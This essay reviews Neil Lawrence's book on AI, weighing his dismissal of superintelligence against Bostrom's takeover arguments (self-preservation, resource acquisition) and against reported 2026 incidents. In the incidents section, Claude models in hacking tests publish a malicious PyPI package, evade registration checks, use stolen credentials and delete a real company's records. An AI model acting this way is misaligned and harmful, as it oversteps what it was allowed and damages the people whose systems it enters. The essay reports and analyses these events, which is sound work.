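Donald suggested several women Lawrence could have used as examples, among them Ada Lovelace, Grace Hopper and Wendy Hall, who had endorsed the book. She could not say whether they would have fitted his narrative, but at least two of her examples fit it very well. One is the film star Hedy Lamarr, who helped to develop frequency hopping, in which a transmitter keeps changing channel so that an enemy cannot easily follow or jam it. This is relevant to Lawrence's Normandy chapter, where he explains that radio messages are easy to overhear.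 Donald also describes the women who did the calculations at the Harvard Observatory from 1880. The director, Edward Pickering, hired them because they were cheap, and two of them, Annie Jump Cannon and Henrietta Swan Leavitt, went on to do fundamental work on classifying stars and measuring their distance. People called such workers computers, which makes them an especially good example for a book about machines taking over human mental work.

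## Its view of AI risk, and its use in policy discussion

Lawrence's case against superintelligence fills only a few pages of the first chapter and, unlike many of his stories, is easy to follow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and warned that people might be unable to control it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularised the idea of the technological singularity, a moment when machines become clever enough to design themselves, after which each generation is more intelligent than the one before. Lawrence writes of the singularity, "I think this is hooey", and calls Bostrom's definition flawed for the same reason.

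### The argument from Top Trumps

Lawrence objects that both ideas treat intelligence as a single quantity. He compares it to Top Trumps, a children's game in which each card lists a vehicle's top speed, carrying capacity and so on, and players choose a category to compete in. A Ferrari F40 beats a Ford Transit van on speed but loses on carrying capacity, so which vehicle is better depends on the job.

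He thinks the same is true of minds. People who know the context can rank decisions, such as two plans for delivering a parcel. But a decision-maker will meet many contexts and may do well in some and badly in others, so Lawrence sees "no easy way" of ranking decision-makers without knowing the task. In his view, Bostrom and Kurzweil confuse the intelligence of a decision with the intelligence of an entity. He says that to the extent the singularity will happen, it already has, because machines overtook people at arithmetic and communication long ago and already help to build their successors.

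Several reviewers welcomed this. Fred Skulthorp, in *The Critic*, thought Lawrence was at his best when he used plain descriptions of AI to criticise Bostrom and Kurzweil. Skulthorp also enjoyed how Lawrence replaced "AI" with "computers and statistics" in the names of grand conferences. John Thornhill, who included the book among the *Financial Times*'s best summer books on technology, summed up its message as "Ignore the doomsayers". Wilkins (2024) reviewed it for *New Scientist* alongside new books by Bostrom, Kurzweil and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and recommended Lawrence and Vallor over "fantastical visions of the future".

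Wilkins was sceptical for a different reason, faulting Bostrom for assuming that engineers can build a machine with human-like general intelligence at all. Lawrence's Top Trumps argument doesn't settle whether they can, because someone could accept that intelligence has many dimensions and still expect a machine to match people in all of them.

### Bostrom's answer

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not need a single scale. One card dominates another if it is at least as good in every category and better in at least one. Neither the Ferrari nor the van dominates the other, so no one can rank them. But a third card could dominate both, and Bostrom's superintelligence is roughly such a card. Lawrence and his school friends made cards like that themselves and found that they spoiled the game.

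Lawrence also compares intelligence to rock, paper, scissors, where each choice beats one rival and loses to the other. This comparison has the same weakness, since a fourth choice could beat all three while they still beat one another in a circle.

Lawrence therefore needs a further claim, that a mind cannot be strong in every respect because some strengths come at the expense of others. This is true of vehicles, because a car can't be both as low as a Ferrari and as roomy as a van. He thinks it is true of minds as well, because if people's emotional intelligence results from their limited ability to communicate, a machine might be unable to acquire it without having the same limit. But a business that needs both speed and carrying capacity can buy a Ferrari and a van. Lawrence describes Amazon's supply chain as an intelligence that belongs to a whole "ecosystem of decision-making", and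 the owners of such a system can likewise add as many specialised programs as they like.

His answer on the singularity also misses the main worry. Kurzweil's singularity begins when machines no longer need people to design the next generation, whereas people designed each earlier generation, using machines as tools.

Bostrom's case for takeover risk, the possibility that AI systems come to act beyond human control and displace people from power, depends even less on ranking minds. He set out its two main claims in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The second, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. These include staying switched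 on, gaining resources and preventing anyone from changing that goal.

The danger Bostrom describes is a capable system that pursues a goal people can no longer correct. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even if it hated no one, it would have a reason to resist being switched off, since that would stop it making paperclips, and a reason to take over materials that people need. It would not have to excel at everything. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists particular skills that would matter, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation, and argues that a system good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the others.

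Lawrence's clever reply is that even the simplest person balances conflicting goals and holds back when unsure. A machine that wrecked the world to make paperclips would therefore be worse than people at something important, so by Bostrom's own definition it would not be a superintelligence. This may be right about the word, but Bostrom's claim is that a machine could be very good at achieving its aims without those aims being sensible. Such a machine would be just as harmful if it didn't meet the definition.

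Lawrence's argument from uncertainty is stronger. Small errors in a forecast grow as it reaches further ahead, and beyond some point more computing power hardly helps. A machine could not plan a takeover years in advance with the confidence of a chess player who sees a forced win. This limits how far intelligence can go, but Lawrence expects the limit to lie well above human ability, and some people have seized power despite planning under the same uncertainty.

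Bostrom's argument also has a gap. It explains what a capable system with a fixed goal would have reason to do, but not whether companies will build systems that behave this way or whether people will be able to stop them. Evidence about real systems is more useful for answering those questions than definitions are.

### Ill will and the incidents of 2026

In the first chapter, Lawrence lists things he has built with AI, including tools for designing Formula One cars and for delivering Christmas parcels. He writes that none of them has shown him "any ill will", or expressed much at all. The joke is true of those systems, but they made predictions or recommendations within a narrow task, and AI models now act for hours on their own.

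In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes how four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

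The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the site where programmers get most software written in Python. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find money to buy one. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

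Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation by rerunning the model from various points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did little to change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the exercise covered it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

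Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. These findings are consistent with Lawrence's remark about ill will, but the remark is much less reassuring than he makes it sound. Bostrom's point applies here on a small scale, because the absence of malice did not make the people whose systems Mythos 5 entered any safer.

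The incidents also bear on Lawrence's view, expressed in his comments on the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, that the intelligent response to uncertainty is to hold back. Mythos 5 encountered several signs that it was on the real internet, and responded by noting that its next step would work either way. A system can evidently be capable enough to break into a company and still lack the caution that Lawrence thinks intelligence involves. This combination makes such a system dangerous, and it supports his view that a system can have some abilities without others.

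None of these incidents came close to a takeover. Each model worked alone on its assigned exercise, without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its released products. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. In a simulated repeat, its newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, which is still uncomfortably high but down from about 80% for Mythos 5.

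There are also reasons to be cautious about the finding of no concealment. Mythos 5 was readier to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and its reasoning would have led one of Anthropic's automated monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic was assessing its own product, although it has also given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate. The assessment leaves out a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that incident had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain the series of unauthorised actions it took.

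The second half of Lawrence's joke has dated more than the first, because these systems express themselves at great length. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

### The charge of equivocation

In a critical review, Publishers Weekly complained that Lawrence equivocates so much that "it's hard to tell where he stands". The reviewer cited his description of himself as "an optimist about AI" and his accusation that technology companies are "deploying software systems that cannot be controlled". In the magazine's feature *These New Books Will Help You Understand AI* (2024), however, Liz Scheier introduced the book as "another call for caution".

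The two statements are compatible, because someone can be optimistic about what a technology could do and alarmed by the people in charge of it. Lawrence's examples of good uses include a Ugandan laboratory's work helping the UN listen to rural radio phone-ins for words such as "flood" and "famine". He dismisses the hypothetical danger of a superintelligence, but fears System Zero (the use of personal data to steer people) and the digital oligarchy (the companies that profit from it).

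In his Spectator review, Jeffries notes that Lawrence "swerves such doom-mongery" about the end of civilisation, then quotes his most alarming warnings. Lawrence says that people are "sleepwalking into slavery" because AI models do 80 per cent of people's work and leave them steadily worse at the other 20. He predicts 10,000 repeats of the Horizon scandal, in which the British Post Office trusted faulty accounting software and wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches. He also compares software engineers to medieval scribes who control the written word but have "no idea of a moral code". Jeffries found this unexpected from a man who had worked for Jeff Bezos and holds a chair supported by Google's money.

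Ethics Unwrapped gives a more neutral summary, although it attributes the singularity to Bostrom, whereas Lawrence attributes it to Kurzweil. It reports that Lawrence is not worried about an AI takeover but has four other concerns. The first two are System Zero and the digital oligarchy, and the third is that companies do not understand their own systems. For example, after the 2016 US election, Mark Zuckerberg called it a "crazy idea" that Facebook had helped Donald Trump to win. An eleven-month investigation by the company then found that a Russian organisation had used Facebook to reach 126 million Americans. The fourth concern is that generative AI could manipulate people if it comes to understand them well.

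The last two worries bring Lawrence closer to Bostrom than the word "hooey" suggests. Bostrom also fears systems that their makers don't understand, and social manipulation is one of the skills on his list. Lewis mentions in his review that Lawrence ends the book with Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The poem is a good short illustration of Bostrom's argument. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water. The broom is neither superintelligent nor hostile, but it floods the house because it keeps doing its task and he doesn't know the spell to stop it.

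Publishers Weekly was therefore wrong to call the book's optimism and its warnings inconsistent, but the book does contain a related tension. Lawrence believes that companies already deploy software they cannot control, and he gives little reason to think that the problem will stay manageable as the software becomes more capable. He can fairly say that the present harms deserve more attention without treating the danger from more capable software as nonsense.

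### What Lawrence would do about it

Clegg took Lawrence's essential point to be that AI must not make life-changing decisions without a human check, but complained that the book "doesn't really suggest how we get practically from here to there". Jeffries thought Lawrence wanted to reduce the technology companies' power, and also pointed out that he doesn't say how.

In April 2026, Lawrence and Wendy Hall gave evidence to MPs for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Asked about the global AI race, Lawrence objected to the idea of a race because he said it implies one winner and draws Britain towards goals that don't help its citizens. He compared the mood since ChatGPT to Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, in which frightened people seize on an ordinary man as a prophet. Though sceptical about superintelligence, he called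 AI "one of the most transformative technologies we are ever likely to see".

Two weeks later, Lawrence (2026) complained in *AI Policy's Missing Half* that almost everyone who advises the government on AI has something to sell. He wanted ministers to use existing competition law to keep markets open to smaller suppliers, and to use public contracts to give British firms their first customers. His favourite example is South Cambridgeshire District Council, where planning officers set up their own AI clubs. Researchers from Cambridge and Liverpool are helping them build planning tools that the officers design and maintain themselves. Lawrence told the MPs that the work cost about £20,000.

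This partly answers Jeffries, since it would give the large companies less power over how public bodies use AI. It also follows from the Horizon example, which Lawrence described to the committee as a technology deployed centrally without engaging the people affected. It answers Clegg less fully, because although planning officers who build their own software will probably understand it better, that doesn't establish who must check a decision or what happens if the check fails.

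Hall came closer to that problem. She wanted Britain to lead in testing AI products before companies release them. She also told the MPs that AI companies "cry wolf all the time", and that there was a good deal of hype, along with some genuine care, in Anthropic's statement that its Mythos system was too dangerous to release. After the summer's incidents, her case for testing looks stronger than her complaint about hype. But those incidents happened during tests, and Anthropic admits that its earlier checks had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour, so testing also has to be safe and look for the right things.

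Lawrence did not soften his view of superintelligence in the same period. According to the summary of his Hg podcast interview, he says superintelligence advocates have a naive idea of intelligence, and that members of the public ask him for better healthcare and education, "not killer robots". The public's priorities are a good guide to what governments should fund, but they don't reliably show whether a technical risk is real.

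### Evidence of influence on policy

The book's endorsements are the easiest evidence to find that it reached policymakers, but also the weakest. Three came from people with public positions. General Mark Milley praised the book for arguing that people must never give up control of decisions of great consequence, but he had retired as chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff the year before it came out. Jean Innes, of the Alan Turing Institute, mainly praised how well Lawrence connects science and the humanities.

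Lord Petitgas, the UK prime minister's special adviser on business and investment, is the most interesting of the three. He said his main lesson was the difference between intelligence as a property and intelligence as an entity, which is central to the "hooey" argument. So at least one person close to the prime minister had absorbed the idea, but he had little time to use it because Rishi Sunak's government lost the general election on 4 July 2024, four weeks after the book came out.

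The historian and former headmaster Anthony Seldon used the book's ideas in his own argument, in an article warning that there were two years left to save learning from AI. According to Lawrence's page, Seldon drew on several of the ideas in discussing how to stop AI from eroding people's humanity. The article brought them into public debate about education, though that falls short of influencing a decision by a minister or a school. John Edwards reviewed the book for the *Data & Policy* blog in December 2024, which brought it to readers with a professional interest in policy.

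Lawrence has also used the phrase in policy discussion himself. In late 2024 he argued in the *Financial Times* that technology should free nurses to spend time with patients, and ai@cam, the Cambridge AI programme he chairs, titled its summary *Neil Lawrence: AI cannot replace the atomic human*. This shows how he wants people to use the idea, but not whether anyone in government has adopted it.

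It is also unclear whether the book led to Lawrence's invitations, because a professor with his experience could have expected them without it. He was advising on AI policy long before he published the book. Hall reminded the committee in April 2026 that she and Lawrence had both sat on the AI Council, which grew out of her review for Theresa May's government, and he had also advised Parliament in 2023. When he introduced himself to the committee, he mentioned his Cambridge chair and his post as chief scientist of a company called Trent AI, but not the book. His article about the session does not mention it either. In September 2026 he was the guest on The Health Foundation's podcast episode *Should we worry about AI in health care?* (2026), which was prompted by "doomsday headlines" about AI.

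A reference to the book by name in an official report or a parliamentary debate would be much stronger evidence than another invitation. Even an official who spoke of "System Zero" might have picked up the term elsewhere, since Lawrence was already using it in 2017.
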